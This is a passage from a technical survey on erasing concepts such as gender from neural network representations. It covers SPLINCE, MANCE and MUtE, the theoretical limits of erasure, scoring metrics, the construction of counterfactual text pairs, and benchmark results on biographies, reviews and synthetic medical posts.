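The first makes the class means equal, which gives linear guardedness. The second preserves each coordinate's covariance with the label, so the edit doesn't change the covariance between any frozen linear classifier's score and the label ($w\cdot P\gamma = w\cdot\gamma$).

In a space with hundreds of dimensions many matrices satisfy both conditions. SPLINCE takes the one that moves the samples least, which Holstege and colleagues prove is unique. With mean squared distance as the measure, the solution for a two-valued concept and label works out to

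$$x' = x - \delta\,\frac{\tilde w\cdot(x-\mu)}{\tilde w\cdot\delta}, \qquad \tilde w = \Sigma^{-1}(\delta - \kappa\gamma), \qquad \kappa = \frac{\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma}{\gamma^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\gamma}.$$

Without the term $\kappa\gamma$, this is the two-class formula for LEACE. Both methods move samples along $\delta$ and differ only in how far they move each one. The number $\kappa$ makes $\tilde w\cdot\gamma = 0$, so under SPLINCE the distance a sample moves is uncorrelated with its label.

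There is no solution when $\gamma$ is a multiple of $\delta$, because the matrix would have to delete and preserve the same vector. With many professions, SPLINCE must preserve one covariance vector for each, and it fails whenever some linear combination of them equals $\delta$. This happens, for instance, when gender affects the representations only through profession, so that women and men within each profession have the same mean. The overall means for women and men are then differently weighted averages of the profession means, so their difference is a linear combination of the vectors SPLINCE must preserve.

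A near miss can be almost as bad. Let $p$ be the share of women, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the shares of women and men who are nurses. The covariance splits into two parts:

$$\gamma = p(1-p)(r_1 - r_0)\,\delta + \text{(average covariance within each gender)}.$$

The first part lies along the direction that SPLINCE must delete. In the running example, suppose that nurses are the people whose clinical vocabulary exceeds 2, and that the scatter has variances 4 and 1 in both classes. Then 98 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men are nurses, and $\gamma$ is about (0.82, 0.76). Its cosine with $v$ is 0.994, so by the overlap bound the edit must stretch some vector more than ninefold. If C is again the reference point, B moves from (2, 4) to about (18.6, 16.4), far outside the data.

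SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the label, as designed, but the *correlation* between the frozen classifier's score and the label drops from 0.85 to 0.17, the same as with LEACE. With only one dimension left after erasure, SPLINCE can only scale up LEACE's output, here by a factor of about 17. The example is harsh because a real representation has many other coordinates. Some of them may predict profession among women and among men separately, which would move $\gamma$ away from $\delta$.

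SPLINCE also leaves gender linearly detectable within professions whenever the professions differ in their gender balance. Suppose that after the edit nurses had mean $m_1$ whatever their gender, and everyone else had mean $m_0$. The means for women and men would then differ by $(r_1 - r_0)(m_1 - m_0)$, where $r_1$ and $r_0$ are the shares of women and men who are nurses. Linear guardedness makes this difference zero, so $m_1 = m_0$, which would remove the covariance with the profession label that SPLINCE is designed to preserve. SPLINCE resolves this conflict, which He and colleagues prove in general, in favour of the task.

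Holstege and colleagues tested SPLINCE on the biographies and on Winobias, a set of sentences that tests whether a model links pronouns to occupations by gender stereotype. They report that it removed the protected attribute with less damage to the main task than other erasers. Their equal-loss theorem implies that, for a two-class concept, SPLINCE can beat LEACE only if the downstream classifier stays frozen or uses regularization.

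### MANCE: staying near natural representations

SPLINCE protects only labelled features, and it may move samples to places where no real input would fall. MANCE, an eraser by Avitan and colleagues, needs no list of features to protect. It confines each step to directions in which nearby natural representations vary. This is meant to produce a vector that another ordinary input could have produced, with the sample's remaining features intact.

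MANCE looks for neighbours only among unedited representations, even after many rounds, so the erased samples cannot shift the estimated region. It gives more weight to directions in which the neighbours vary a lot. After every eighth round, it trains a new nonlinear probe because removing the easiest trace of the concept may expose another.

The evaluation covers 119 settings. In 39 of them Avitan and colleagues erased one of three concepts from the middle layer of one of 13 language models. For each they chose a feature to preserve:

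- the person's gender in the biographies, while preserving profession;
- the safety of a model's reply, while preserving its helpfulness;
- sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), while preserving which answer the text prefers.

In the other 80 settings, they erased each of 40 attributes from representations of celebrity photographs, once while tracking the five attributes most correlated with the target and once while tracking the five least correlated. For "male", the most correlated attribute was wearing lipstick, with an absolute correlation of about 0.80.

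They reported leakage as the number of percentage points by which a new nonlinear probe beats always guessing the most common class. They set a limit, such as a loss of at most one point in a probe's accuracy on the preserved feature, and measured the lowest leakage each method could achieve within it. They also counted the settings in which each method could meet the limit, because a method that fails in the hard settings would otherwise look good by being scored only on the easy ones.

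With a budget of one point on the 39 language settings, LEACE alone left 19.1 points of leakage, and adding MANCE reduced this to 1.5 without exceeding the budget. Adding MANCE to INLP reduced leakage from 15.2 to 1.8. LEACE was not designed to stop nonlinear probes, so its high leakage is expected.

The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then deletes up to two directions in which the spread of the two classes differs most. Erasure was much harder when the preserved feature was correlated with the concept. When erasing gender while preserving profession, MANCE++ reduced the probe's accuracy to chance in only 3 of 13 models if profession accuracy was allowed to fall by one point, but in 12 of 13 if it was allowed to fall by five. On the photographs with the most correlated attributes, it met the stricter of two limits for 19 of the 40 targets and the looser one for 34. With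 the least correlated attributes, it met them for 39 and 40 targets.

Avitan and colleagues also ran a version that followed the probe's full gradient instead of staying near the natural representations. With a budget of five points, it left 10.0 points of leakage and met the budget in 32 of 39 settings, while MANCE++ left 0.0 on average and met it in 38. This large gap supports their hypothesis, but the unconstrained version also used one global step size in place of MANCE's limit for each sample, so some of the gap may come from steps that were too long. For every iterative method, they also chose the best round using the same test data on which they report results, which probably makes the absolute figures somewhat optimistic.

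The method is slow, too. Erasing gender took about eight minutes on a recent graphics processor, compared with a few seconds for LEACE.

### Limits that no eraser can avoid

SPLINCE and MANCE both ease the conflict between erasing the concept and protecting other features by leaving some trace of the concept. SPLINCE leaves it within professions, and MANCE where its probe can't detect it. If the erased representation $x'$ must be completely independent of the concept $z$, so that no probe can recover $z$, a short calculation gives a limit on how much of the other features can survive.

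Write $I(x';y)$ for the mutual information between $x'$ and the label, the number of bits that one provides about the other, and $H(y\,|\,z)$ for the uncertainty about the label that remains once the concept is known. By the chain rule for information,

$$I(x';y) \;\le\; I(x';y,z) = I(x';z) + I(x';y\,|\,z) = I(x';y\,|\,z) \;\le\; H(y\,|\,z),$$

because independence makes $I(x';z)$ zero. Perfect erasure can therefore preserve at most the part of the label that the concept does not already predict. In the running example, a person's status as a nurse carries 0.99 bits, and only 0.39 of these remain uncertain once gender is known. At least 60 per cent of the information about the label has to go, whether the eraser is linear or not.

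The same limit also applies to accuracy. A classifier that sees only $x'$ must predict "nurse" for the same share $q$ of women and men. Since 98 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men are nurses, it misclassifies at least $0.98 - q$ of the women and at least $q - 0.16$ of the men. With equal numbers of women and men, the average error is at least half of $0.98 - 0.16$, or 41 per cent, so accuracy cannot exceed 59 per cent, only two points more than labelling everyone a nurse would give.

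Erasing a concept requires losing little information from the representation as a whole. The same argument with $x$ in place of the label shows that an eraser must lose at least $I(x;z)$ bits about the original vector, which is at most one bit for a two-valued concept. This unavoidable loss falls on features that correlate with the concept. Any further loss, such as the hundreds of dimensions that INLP deletes, is due to the method.

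Linear guardedness is weaker than independence, so these limits don't always apply to it. They do apply in the running example, because two Gaussian classes with the same covariance have identical distributions once their means coincide.

### Scoring removal and preservation together

Canby and colleagues measure the trade-off with two scores, both based on their validation probes. For an edit that removes the target property, *completeness* reaches 1 when the probe gives every value of the property equal probability. For an edit that sets the property to its counterfactual value, completeness is 1 minus the total variation distance between the probe's output and a distribution with all its probability on that value.

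*Selectivity* compares the output of the probe for another property before and after the edit:

$$s = 1 - \frac{d(P', P)}{m}, \qquad m = \max\big(1 - \min P,\ \max P\big),$$

where $P$ and $P'$ are the two outputs, $d$ is the total variation distance, and $m$ is the largest distance that could occur given $P$. They average both scores over the test samples and combine the averages, $C$ and $S$, into the reliability $2CS/(C+S)$. This harmonic mean is low if either score is low. An edit that does nothing has perfect selectivity, but its low completeness drags the result down, and to zero if completeness is zero.

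In the running example, a validation probe for gender would read only the first coordinate, with log-odds of $x_1 - 4$ that the person is a woman. For the other property, take the classifier's score as the log-odds that clinical vocabulary is high. Orthogonal projection to the mean of all samples then gets these scores:

| Sample | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| A, typical with the concept | 1.00 | 0.71 |
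| B, counterfactual of A | 0.38 | 0.96 |
| C, typical concept-free | 1.00 | 0.52 |

The averages are 0.79 and 0.73, which gives a reliability of 0.76, even though the edit achieves linear guardedness. Setting the first coordinate to 4 for every sample and leaving the other coordinates unchanged would raise all of these scores to 1.

Canby and colleagues used Wikipedia sentences in which BERT had to fill in a verb, such as "locks" or "lock" after "the boy with the keys". The target property was the number of the subject ("boy"), which should decide the verb's form. The other was the number of the noun just before the verb ("keys"), which should not affect it. They used 40 per cent of the sentences to train the validation probes, another 40 per cent to train the edits, and the rest for testing.

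Two of the edits, INLP and R-LACE, remove the subject's grammatical number. AlterRep starts from INLP's probes but moves the vector across their decision boundaries to the side for the opposite number. Three other edits use the gradient of a small neural network to change the vector until the network predicts the opposite number, with a fixed limit on how far each coordinate can move.

The four edits that set the opposite value were more complete and more reliable than the two removals at every layer. Across all the methods, linear edits were more reliable in BERT's later layers, and nonlinear edits were more reliable in the early and middle layers. Canby and colleagues conclude that the well-known objections to causal probing, including that it damages correlated features, apply mainly to removal.

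Part of the gap may come from the scoring, though. A removal gets full completeness only if it leaves the probe exactly undecided, and if the probe still gives one grammatical number 73 per cent, completeness is only 0.54. An edit that sets the opposite value only has to go far enough, so it can overshoot into a region that no real sentence occupies and still score close to 1, as long as the output of the probe for the other noun doesn't change. The comparison is good evidence that these two removal methods seldom reach a neutral point in BERT, but weaker evidence that the opposite-value edits produce realistic vectors.

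### Whether losing a correlated feature is damage

These methods and scores treat the loss of clinical vocabulary, or of anything else correlated with the concept, as damage. But someone who erases gender to keep it out of hiring decisions could reply that preserving these correlated features defeats the purpose, since gender could still be predicted from the remaining words in the biographies after De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted names and pronouns.

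The reply is weak when the goal is diagnosis. If an edit deletes clinical vocabulary along with gender, a researcher cannot tell from a change in the output whether the classifier uses gender, because either deletion could have caused it.

For decisions about people, whether to protect a feature depends on why it correlates with the concept. Clinical vocabulary may reflect real experience of nursing. If so, linear guardedness equalises the group averages by discounting the women's experience. The edit puts sample A, a woman with a lot of clinical vocabulary, in the same place as C, a man with little, while B, a man with the same vocabulary as A, keeps a higher score. Alternatively, biographers may simply mention patients and care more readily when they write about women. In that case the words are weak evidence of who can do the job, and discounting them is the correction one would want.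 The representations look the same in both cases, so one cannot use a covariance matrix or a probe to determine which applies.

Fairness does not settle the matter either, because common measures of it can conflict on the same feature. In the running example, a classifier that labels everyone correctly has no true positive rate gap, the measure used for the biographies. Yet it labels 98 per cent of the women and 16 per cent of the men as nurses, so its answers reveal gender. If the answers must be independent of gender, with 57 per cent of each group labelled "nurse" and as few mistakes as that allows, the classifier still finds every male nurse but misses 42 per cent of the female ones, so erasing gender to close the gap would have opened one.

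## Building counterfactual pairs and scoring erasure against them

The running example includes B, the counterpart of A without the concept, because the example is invented. Real data does not include the biography that someone would have written about a woman had she been a man. Someone has to construct that version, and its flaws affect every score that relies on it.

### Four ways to make a pair

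The easiest method replaces words from a fixed list, such as "she" with "he" and "Mrs" with "Mr", and leaves the other words unchanged. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, note that these lists have limited coverage and are hard to transfer to other languages. A biography may also reveal gender by mentioning maternity leave or a women's college, so substitution can produce a biography of a man who attended a women's college. In the running example, substitution might move A only from (6, 4) to (4, 4), halfway to B. A score based on that pair would understate the concept effect for any classifier that uses gender.

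Human editors can change everything in a text that expresses the concept. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) starts from 2,299 restaurant reviews. The researchers asked crowdworkers to change one aspect of each review (food, service, ambiance or noise) and keep everything else constant. If a review praises the lobster but complains about a rude waiter, one edit makes the waiter friendly and another leaves him out. The edits brought the collection to 15,089 texts. The editors often had to rewrite a lot. On a scale where 0 means identical texts, the edit distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77.

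Human editing is expensive, though, and editors may disagree about what else would have been different. An alternative is to find another real review with the desired labels, which *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) does alongside using human edits. The text is then natural, but a different diner wrote it, so it can also differ from the original in ways that nobody labelled.

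A language model can rewrite texts far more cheaply than people can. Gat and colleagues prompt a model to change the concept while keeping a list of other concepts fixed. But the rewrites depend on what the model associates with the concept, which may include stereotypes.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, avoid this by generating both texts from an explicit causal model. In their simulated interviews with nurses, for example, a nurse's experience band is 0.8 times the age band plus random noise, rounded to 0, 1 or 2. After drawing a value for every concept, they give the values to GPT-4o along with a template for the text and a few invented facts about the nurse, and it writes the interview. The counterfactual takes three more steps:

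1. Keep all the random draws of the original, including the template and the invented facts.
2. Set the chosen concept to its new value.
3. Recompute every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again.

Suppose a nurse is in the youngest age band, 0, and the noise is 0.3. The experience band is then 0, which means 4 to 9 years. Setting the age band to 2 gives 1.6 + 0.3 = 1.9, which rounds to 2, so the nurse now has 20 to 25 years of experience.

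GPT-4o has to choose its words without randomness, because random choices could not be held fixed between the two texts. Toker and colleagues note that it would otherwise often write an entirely new story. Even without randomness, a small change in the prompt may alter incidental details, which the formal definition then counts as effects of the concept. The texts are also synthetic, and the causal model only approximates the world. Toker and colleagues reply that they aim to measure how a classifier uses a concept, which does not require a realistic causal model. That is fair, but a method that works on such texts still needs to be tested on natural ones.

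For images, one can paste the concept in, as Pahde and colleagues did with timestamps, or cut an object out of one photograph and place it on another background. The rest of the image then stays exactly the same. But pasted objects may have visible edges or the wrong lighting, and a network may respond to those. To check for this, one can also paste the object onto a different background of the original kind, where any change in the output comes from the pasting or from incidental differences between backgrounds. Removing a natural artefact is harder than adding one, because one has to invent what was behind it.

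### Checking the pairs

Fluency matters because a classifier may react to clumsy wording instead of the concept. Human ratings and a language model's perplexity can both reveal clumsy rewrites. Toker and colleagues had 13 annotators rate their texts, which scored 4.85 out of 5 for fluency. The annotators also rated whether the same person could have written both texts in parallel worlds, giving an average of 4.44.

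A fluent rewrite may still fail to change the concept. Five people labelled each text in CEBaB, and the majority label matched the goal for 99 per cent of the edits. In LIBERTy, annotators could find or infer 94.2 per cent of the concept values in the texts, but only 84.7 per cent in the simulated job applications. Some of those pairs may therefore not visibly differ in the concept.

The task label should also stay the same if the concept doesn't affect it. For example, changing a nurse's gender should not change the nurse's profession. But making the food terrible should lower a review's overall rating, and removing a symptom from a medical note may change the correct diagnosis.

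The hardest thing to verify about a counterfactual pair is that only the concept changed. Sood (2025), in *One Concept at a Time*, proposes measuring how much the two texts in each pair differ in properties such as length, sentiment and topic. If these differences are strongly correlated with how far the pair moves along the estimated concept direction, the direction partly encodes those properties. Sood also suggests estimating the direction separately on two random halves of the pairs and rejecting it if the estimates disagree. Agreement alone is weak evidence that the direction encodes only the concept, because if every rewrite makes the text longer, both estimates will include length.

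A useful control is to have the same editor or language model paraphrase a text without changing the concept. The distance between the representations of the text and its paraphrase measures how much rewriting alone moves a representation.

### Features that the concept causes

A patient's age may affect both whether she has a symptom and how her doctor writes the note. Age is then a confounder and must be the same in both notes of a pair. If the symptom is a fever, it may also cause sweating, which makes sweating a mediator. Without the fever, the patient would not have been sweating, so the counterfactual note should omit both.

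Gat and colleagues explain that letting mediators change measures the total effect of a concept, while holding them fixed measures its direct effect. This choice can determine the result. For example, in LIBERTy's causal model for job applications, gender affects an applicant's quality only through features such as education and work experience, so it has a total effect on quality but no direct effect.

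In the running example, B keeps A's value of 4 because gender is assumed not to cause the difference in clinical vocabulary. Suppose instead that biographers write more about patients when their subject is a woman, and that this accounts for the whole average difference of 3. The true counterpart of A would then be (2, 1), which is where projection along $v$ to the concept-free mean puts A. The projection therefore gives the correct counterfactual only under the second assumption, although the vectors are the same in both cases.

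Telling a language model which features are mediators may not be enough to get accurate counterfactuals. Toker and colleagues compared four prompts for rewriting job applications and measured how closely each reproduced the total effects. They say the prompt that let mediators change worked best, but in their table its average error is 0.57, compared with 0.54 for a prompt that held every other concept fixed. The language model may have predicted poorly how the mediators would change.

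### Absence, and a switch between two values

The natural target for erasing a symptom is the same patient's note without that symptom. But "without" can mean that the note never mentions a fever or that it explicitly rules one out, and a classifier may treat these notes differently. In CEBaB, the value "unknown" means that the review doesn't mention the aspect. Abraham and colleagues note that INLP can only estimate changes to "unknown", since it removes a concept and cannot change it from one value to another, such as from bad food to good food.

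There is no gender-free counterfactual for scoring gender erasure, because the counterpart of a woman's biography is a man's biography, which expresses gender just as much. Toker and colleagues consider erasure ill-defined for such concepts and apply LEACE only to their medical texts, where a symptom can be absent.

Even when the concept is a symptom, LEACE is not designed to produce the representation a sample would have without it. In the running example, it moves A only halfway to the typical concept-free sample. When a concept switches between two values, it is more natural to test an edit meant to produce the other value, or to test only whether erasure makes both members of a pair the same. The calculations below still treat B as the concept-free member so that the running example can be used for both tests.

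### The match test and the collapse test

Let $x$ be the representation of a with-concept sample, $\tilde x$ that of its true concept-free counterpart, and $e$ the edit. An edit passes the **match test** if it turns the sample into its untouched counterpart, and the **collapse test** if it sends both members of the pair to the same point:

$$\text{match: } e(x) = \tilde x, \qquad\qquad \text{collapse: } e(x) = e(\tilde x).$$

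A projection passes the match test exactly when it passes the collapse test and leaves the counterpart unchanged. If it maps both members of the pair to the same point and does not move the counterpart, that point must be $\tilde x$. Conversely, if $e(x) = \tilde x$, then $e(\tilde x) = e(e(x)) = e(x) = \tilde x$, because applying a projection twice gives the same result as applying it once.

The table shows several edits of A = (6, 4) and B = (2, 4). The match distance is measured from the edited A to the original B, and the collapse distance from the edited A to the edited B. The last column is the distance between the class means after the edit.

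| Edit, applied to every sample | A lands on | B lands on | Match distance | Collapse distance | Distance between class means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 4) | (2, 4) | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Project along $v$ to the concept-free mean | (2, 1) | (0.56, 2.92) | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Set the first coordinate to 4 | (4, 4) | (4, 4) | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Set the first coordinate to 2 | (2, 4) | (2, 4) | 0 | 0 | 3 |
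| Move everything to (2, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 1) | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Projection along $v$ fails both tests. After the edit, the frozen classifier gives A a score of −1, while the true counterpart B scores 2. The projection also does not map A and B to the same point, because they differ by (4, 0) and it removes only the part of that difference along $v$. An orthogonal projection multiplies the distance between the members of a pair by $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\theta}$, where $\theta$ is the angle between their difference and $v$. Here the cosine is 0.8, so 60 per cent of the distance remains. Changing the reference point does not affect this distance, because it shifts both members equally.

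Setting the first coordinate to 4 passes the collapse test because A and B become identical, but it fails the match test because the resulting point is neither the original A nor the original B. The classifier in the example doesn't use the first coordinate, so its answers stay the same, but the shift could change another frozen classifier's answers.

An erasure that moves every sample to the same point also passes the collapse test, although it destroys all information. The test should therefore compare the collapse distance of true pairs with the distance that remains between unrelated samples.

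### Why true absence can leave the concept predictable

Setting the first coordinate to 2 turns A into B exactly but leaves the class means at (2, 4) and (2, 1). If clinical vocabulary has variance 1 within each class, thresholding it at 2.5 still predicts gender with 93 per cent accuracy, compared with 96 per cent for the best probe before the edit.

Even a correct edit would have this result. If someone rewrote every woman's biography as that of an otherwise identical man, the rewritten texts would still contain more clinical vocabulary than the original men's biographies. Making a concept unpredictable is therefore a different goal from making it truly absent.

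Guerner, Svete and colleagues give a starker example from grammar in *A Geometric Notion of Causal Probing*. In it, a language model encodes the next verb on one axis and its number (singular or plural) on another, and a small language uses "walk" only in the plural and "go" only in the singular. Deleting the number axis is clearly the right way to erase number, but all 0.88 bits of information about number remain because the verb alone reveals it. The only orthogonal projection that removes this information also deletes the verb axis, which erases the whole representation.

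Guerner and colleagues therefore change the measurement instead of the edit. They combine the concept part of one representation with the remaining part of another, independently drawn one, which breaks the correlation between the two parts, and measure how much information about the concept the remaining part still carries. By this measure, deleting the number axis is correct. However, some of the combinations are vectors that would never occur naturally, and the model's predictions on these vectors may be less meaningful.

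### Scoring the distance and the outputs

Few edits pass either test exactly, so one needs to measure how close they come. In the representation, the natural scores divide the match and collapse distances by the original distance between the members of the pair:

$$\frac{\|e(x) - \tilde x\|}{\|x - \tilde x\|} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{\|e(x) - e(\tilde x)\|}{\|x - \tilde x\|}.$$

For projection along $v$, these are 0.75 and 0.6. A score of 0 is perfect, and a match score above 1 means the edit moved the sample further from its counterpart.

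Distances treat all directions alike, but a downstream classifier $f$ may depend on only a few of them. The remaining share of the original output difference measures collapse in the output, summed over all pairs:

$$R = \frac{\sum |f(e(x)) - f(e(\tilde x))|}{\sum |f(x) - f(\tilde x)|}.$$

A second frozen classifier guesses gender with the score $x_1 - 4$. It scores A at 2 and B at −2 before the projection along $v$, and at −2 and −3.44 after it. The difference shrinks from 4 to 1.44, so $R = 0.36$. For the nurse classifier, the original difference is zero and $R$ is undefined, even though the projection creates a difference of 1.92. The numerator and denominator should therefore be reported along with $R$.

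Erasure can also serve as an estimate of the concept effect. The true effect of removing the concept is $f(\tilde x) - f(x)$, and the estimate is $f(e(x)) - f(x)$. Subtracting one from the other cancels $f(x)$, so the error is

$$|f(e(x)) - f(\tilde x)|,$$

which is the match test applied to the output. For the nurse classifier, the true effect is 0 and the projection estimates −3, an error of 3. For the gender classifier, the estimate of −4 is exactly right. The same edit of the same sample can thus be badly wrong for one classifier and perfect for another, so an edit's output scores cannot be carried over to a new classifier.

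With several classes, the effect is a vector of changes in the class probabilities. Abraham and colleagues compare the true and estimated vectors by their Euclidean distance, by their cosine distance (which ignores size), and by the difference between their lengths (which ignores direction). If the true effect is (−0.3, 0.3) and the estimate is (0.3, −0.3), the lengths are equal although the estimate has the wrong sign, and the cosine distance is at its maximum of 2. The cosine distance is undefined when the true effect is zero. It is best to compute the error for each pair before averaging, because otherwise an overestimate on one pair can cancel an underestimate on another.

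Sometimes only the ranking of concepts matters, for instance when an auditor wants to know whether a hiring model responds more to gender than to experience. Gat and colleagues call an explanation method order-faithful if, for any two concept changes $c_1$ and $c_2$,

$$S(c_1) > S(c_2) \iff \text{effect}(c_1) > \text{effect}(c_2),$$

where $S$ is the effect that the method reports. Halving every estimate would increase the errors but preserve the order. Now suppose that removing a mention of hospital work lowers A's nurse score by 1 and that erasure estimates this correctly. Erasing gender seems to lower the score by 3 but truly lowers it by 0, so the estimates rank the two changes the wrong way round. Toker and colleagues turn the definition into a score by computing how often the estimated and true differences between two concept changes have the same sign. Random guessing would get about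 half of them right.

Gat and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only observed data can be order-faithful in every case, because an unobserved confounder can reverse the true order without changing the data. Projection along the difference of means has this problem. It gives an estimate of −3 both when gender causes the extra clinical vocabulary, and the true effect is −3, and when it doesn't, and the true effect is 0.

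### What to compare the scores with

Leaving the representation unedited is the simplest baseline. It estimates every concept effect as zero, which is right for the nurse classifier and off by 4 for the gender classifier. A low average error may therefore only mean that most of the classifiers tested hardly use the concept.

The random-direction control from amnesic probing is weak here because removing one random direction out of 768 leaves about 99.9 per cent of the distance between the members of a pair. A fairer control also shifts each sample in a random direction, as far as the concept edit moved it.

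The hardest baseline to beat replaces the true counterpart with an unrelated concept-free sample, such as C in the running example. Using C to estimate the effect for A gives an error of 3 for the nurse classifier and 0 for the gender classifier, the same as projection along $v$. The errors match because the projection moves A exactly onto C, a typical concept-free sample, instead of onto A's own counterpart.

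Abraham and colleagues strengthen this baseline by choosing an unrelated review whose other labels match the true counterpart's. In the example, this would be a man with as much clinical vocabulary as A. An edit that can't beat this baseline has kept little about the individual sample beyond what the labels record.

### MUtE: building the eraser around pairs

Saillenfest's MUtE is an eraser that makes each sample and its counterfactual share one erased point by construction. It is not a projection. It uses a separate invertible map for each class, $f_1$ for samples with the concept and $f_0$ for the rest, and each map turns the distribution of its class into the same standard bell-shaped distribution. The distributions of the erased classes are then identical, so no probe can tell them apart. Because the maps are invertible, one can also go through the shared space and out the other side:

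$$\tilde x = f_0^{-1}(f_1(x)).$$

This $\tilde x$ is MUtE's counterfactual for a with-concept sample $x$. Since $f_0(\tilde x) = f_1(x)$, the two have the same erased representation.

To build the maps, MUtE first applies the same rotation to all representations. Then, within each class and coordinate, it replaces every value with the value at the same percentile of a standard normal distribution. It repeats these two steps with new rotations, 70 times for the biographies. The first round sends the median of each class to zero, so MUtE's counterfactuals mostly move along the line between the two class centres.

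The collapse guarantee applies only to the counterfactuals that MUtE generates, which may not be the true ones. Infinitely many pairs of maps would make the two distributions identical, and each pair matches women with men differently. Saillenfest picks one pair by assuming that a concept mostly shifts representations by a constant amount.

With the uneven bell-shaped scatter from earlier (variances 4 and 1 in both classes), MUtE would subtract each class's mean and divide by its standard deviations. A is the mean of its class, so its counterfactual would be the mean of the other class, (2, 1). Like projection along $v$, MUtE would thus wrongly remove clinical vocabulary that gender did not cause.

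MUtE also has to predict the class of each new sample before it can choose a map. Because B has so much clinical vocabulary, the best linear probe gives it a 92 per cent chance of being a woman's biography. To produce the concept-free version of B, MUtE would therefore move it to (−2, 1) instead of leaving it at (2, 4). Saillenfest observed the same kind of error on synthetic data, where misclassified samples moved in roughly the opposite of the correct direction.

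When Saillenfest trained new classifiers on the erased biographies, they predicted professions with 70.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 80.0 per cent on the originals. The typical gap between the true positive rates for women and men fell from 0.164 to 0.091. On tweets, erasing the author's race, inferred from dialect, reduced the accuracy of sentiment prediction from 75.8 to 71.0 per cent. Two other nonlinear erasers did much worse on the biographies (55.4 and 51.2 per cent) but slightly better on the tweets.

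Using the counterfactuals as extra training data lowered accuracy less. Saillenfest trained a profession classifier on 50,000 unedited biographies plus a generated counterfactual for each. Accuracy fell from 78.3 to 76.1 per cent, and the gap shrank from 0.171 to 0.105. This training makes the classifier fairer, but the classifier still runs on unedited representations, so gender isn't hidden from anyone who can see the vectors.

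### Reading edited vectors as text

In *A Practical Method for Generating String Counterfactuals*, Avitan, Cotterell and colleagues (2025) turn edited vectors back into text, which shows how an edited vector differs from its counterpart in a way that the distance between them cannot. They encode a biography as a single vector, edit the vector, and pass it to an inversion model trained to reconstruct biographies from their vectors. The model generates a first guess, encodes it, compares the result with the edited vector, and revises the text, usually several times.

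Inversion changes the text even when the vector has not been edited. The original biographies had an average perplexity of 22.6 under the language model Mistral 7B, and the unedited reconstructions had 18.2, so the reconstructed text is more predictable than the originals. An edited text should therefore be compared with the reconstruction of the unedited vector, not with the original biography.

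The decoded texts show why erasing gender has no clear target. Avitan and colleagues applied LEACE to the vectors of women's biographies and asked people to judge the gender of the person described in each decoded text. The judges thought 66 per cent were about men and 26 per cent about women, and found 8 per cent unclear. The inversion model was trained on ordinary biographies, which nearly always indicate gender, so its output probably has to indicate one even when the vector no longer determines it.

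Decoding also reveals side effects that no one set out to measure. Avitan and colleagues tested another method, MiMiC, which gives the vectors of one class the mean and covariance of the other. When they used it to turn men's biographies into women's, "maternal" and "domestic" became more common, while "hardware" and "enterprise" became less common. In one lawyer's new biography, family law was added to the practice areas. These changes suggest that the edit also moved features that only correlate with gender, although some of the stereotypes may have come from the inversion model.

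Saillenfest used the same approach to compare MUtE with simpler edits on 628 short biographies. The gender substitution rate is the share of gendered pronouns and titles in the decoded text that match the intended gender. BLEU measures word overlap with a true counterfactual text, which Saillenfest made by substituting words.

| Edit before decoding | Gender substitution rate | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
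| Shift by the difference of class means | 0.46 | 61.0 |
| Linear optimal transport (matches means and covariances) | 0.65 | 60.5 |
| MUtE | 0.85 | 32.9 |
| Linear approximation of MUtE | 0.92 | 31.2 |
| None, using the true counterfactual's own vector | 0.98 | 78.7 |

The last row shows the best result possible with the inversion model. On gender, MUtE comes much closer to that result than the mean shift does, but it loses far more of the rest of the text. In one example, a man with a PhD in mathematics from the University of South Carolina became a woman with a PhD from "Eric University in Pennsylvania".

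Saillenfest argues that the simpler edits overlap more only because they change too little. That explains part of the gap, but the true counterfactuals differ from the originals only in gendered words and still reach 78.7. A good edit should therefore score high on both measures, but none of these edits does.

The inversion model tends to produce fluent text even from a vector that no real biography would have, so a convincing text does not prove that the edited vector is realistic. Encoding the text again and measuring the distance between the new vector and the edited one can reveal the problem, provided one compares this distance with the one obtained by decoding and re-encoding unedited vectors.

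## What tests on counterfactual pairs have found

Researchers have run these tests on restaurant reviews, invented medical posts, court summaries and photographs of birds. Erasure did worse than simple matching in some tests and brought large gains in others. Much of the difference seems to come from how strongly the concept was correlated with other things that mattered.

### INLP on restaurant reviews

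According to Toker and colleagues, CEBaB was the first dataset for testing explanation methods against controlled changes to a text. Abraham and colleagues published it in 2022, and it consists of restaurant reviews edited by people. A classifier predicts a review's rating from one to five stars, and each method estimates how an edit changes the classifier's output without seeing the edited text. INLP erases the edited aspect from the classifier's hidden representation and uses the resulting change in output as its estimate.

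The simple competitor, matching, uses the output on another real review with the same aspect labels as the edited text. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024) point out in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations* that matching was the best method. INLP therefore did not beat a method that ignores everything about the original review except a few labels.

INLP did poorly in this comparison, but matching is unusually easy on this dataset. The reviews are short, and a diner's opinions of the food, service, ambiance and noise probably explain most of the rating. INLP also deletes many directions, so the comparison can't show whether projecting out a single well-chosen direction would have done better.

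Human edits may also favour some methods over others. Gat and colleagues found that having language models rewrite the CEBaB reviews estimated effects better than matching did. Toker and colleagues found that matching did better on their own benchmark, LIBERTy, where an explicit causal model determines the counterfactuals. They argue that the results differ because people and language models both make minimal edits, so CEBaB partly favours methods that edit the way people do.

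### LEACE on invented medical posts

LIBERTy contains the most direct of these tests of a modern eraser. Its medical posts come from a causal model in which the disease comes first. Each invented patient has migraine, sinusitis or influenza with equal probability, and the disease influences seven symptoms, each absent (0), mild (1) or strong (2). Two symptoms also affect a third. The headache score, for example, is

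$$0.7\,[\text{migraine}] + 0.4\,[\text{sinusitis}] + 0.3\,L + 0.3\,N + \text{noise},$$

rounded to 0, 1 or 2, where $L$ is sensitivity to light, $N$ is nasal congestion, and each bracket is 1 if the patient has that disease and 0 otherwise.

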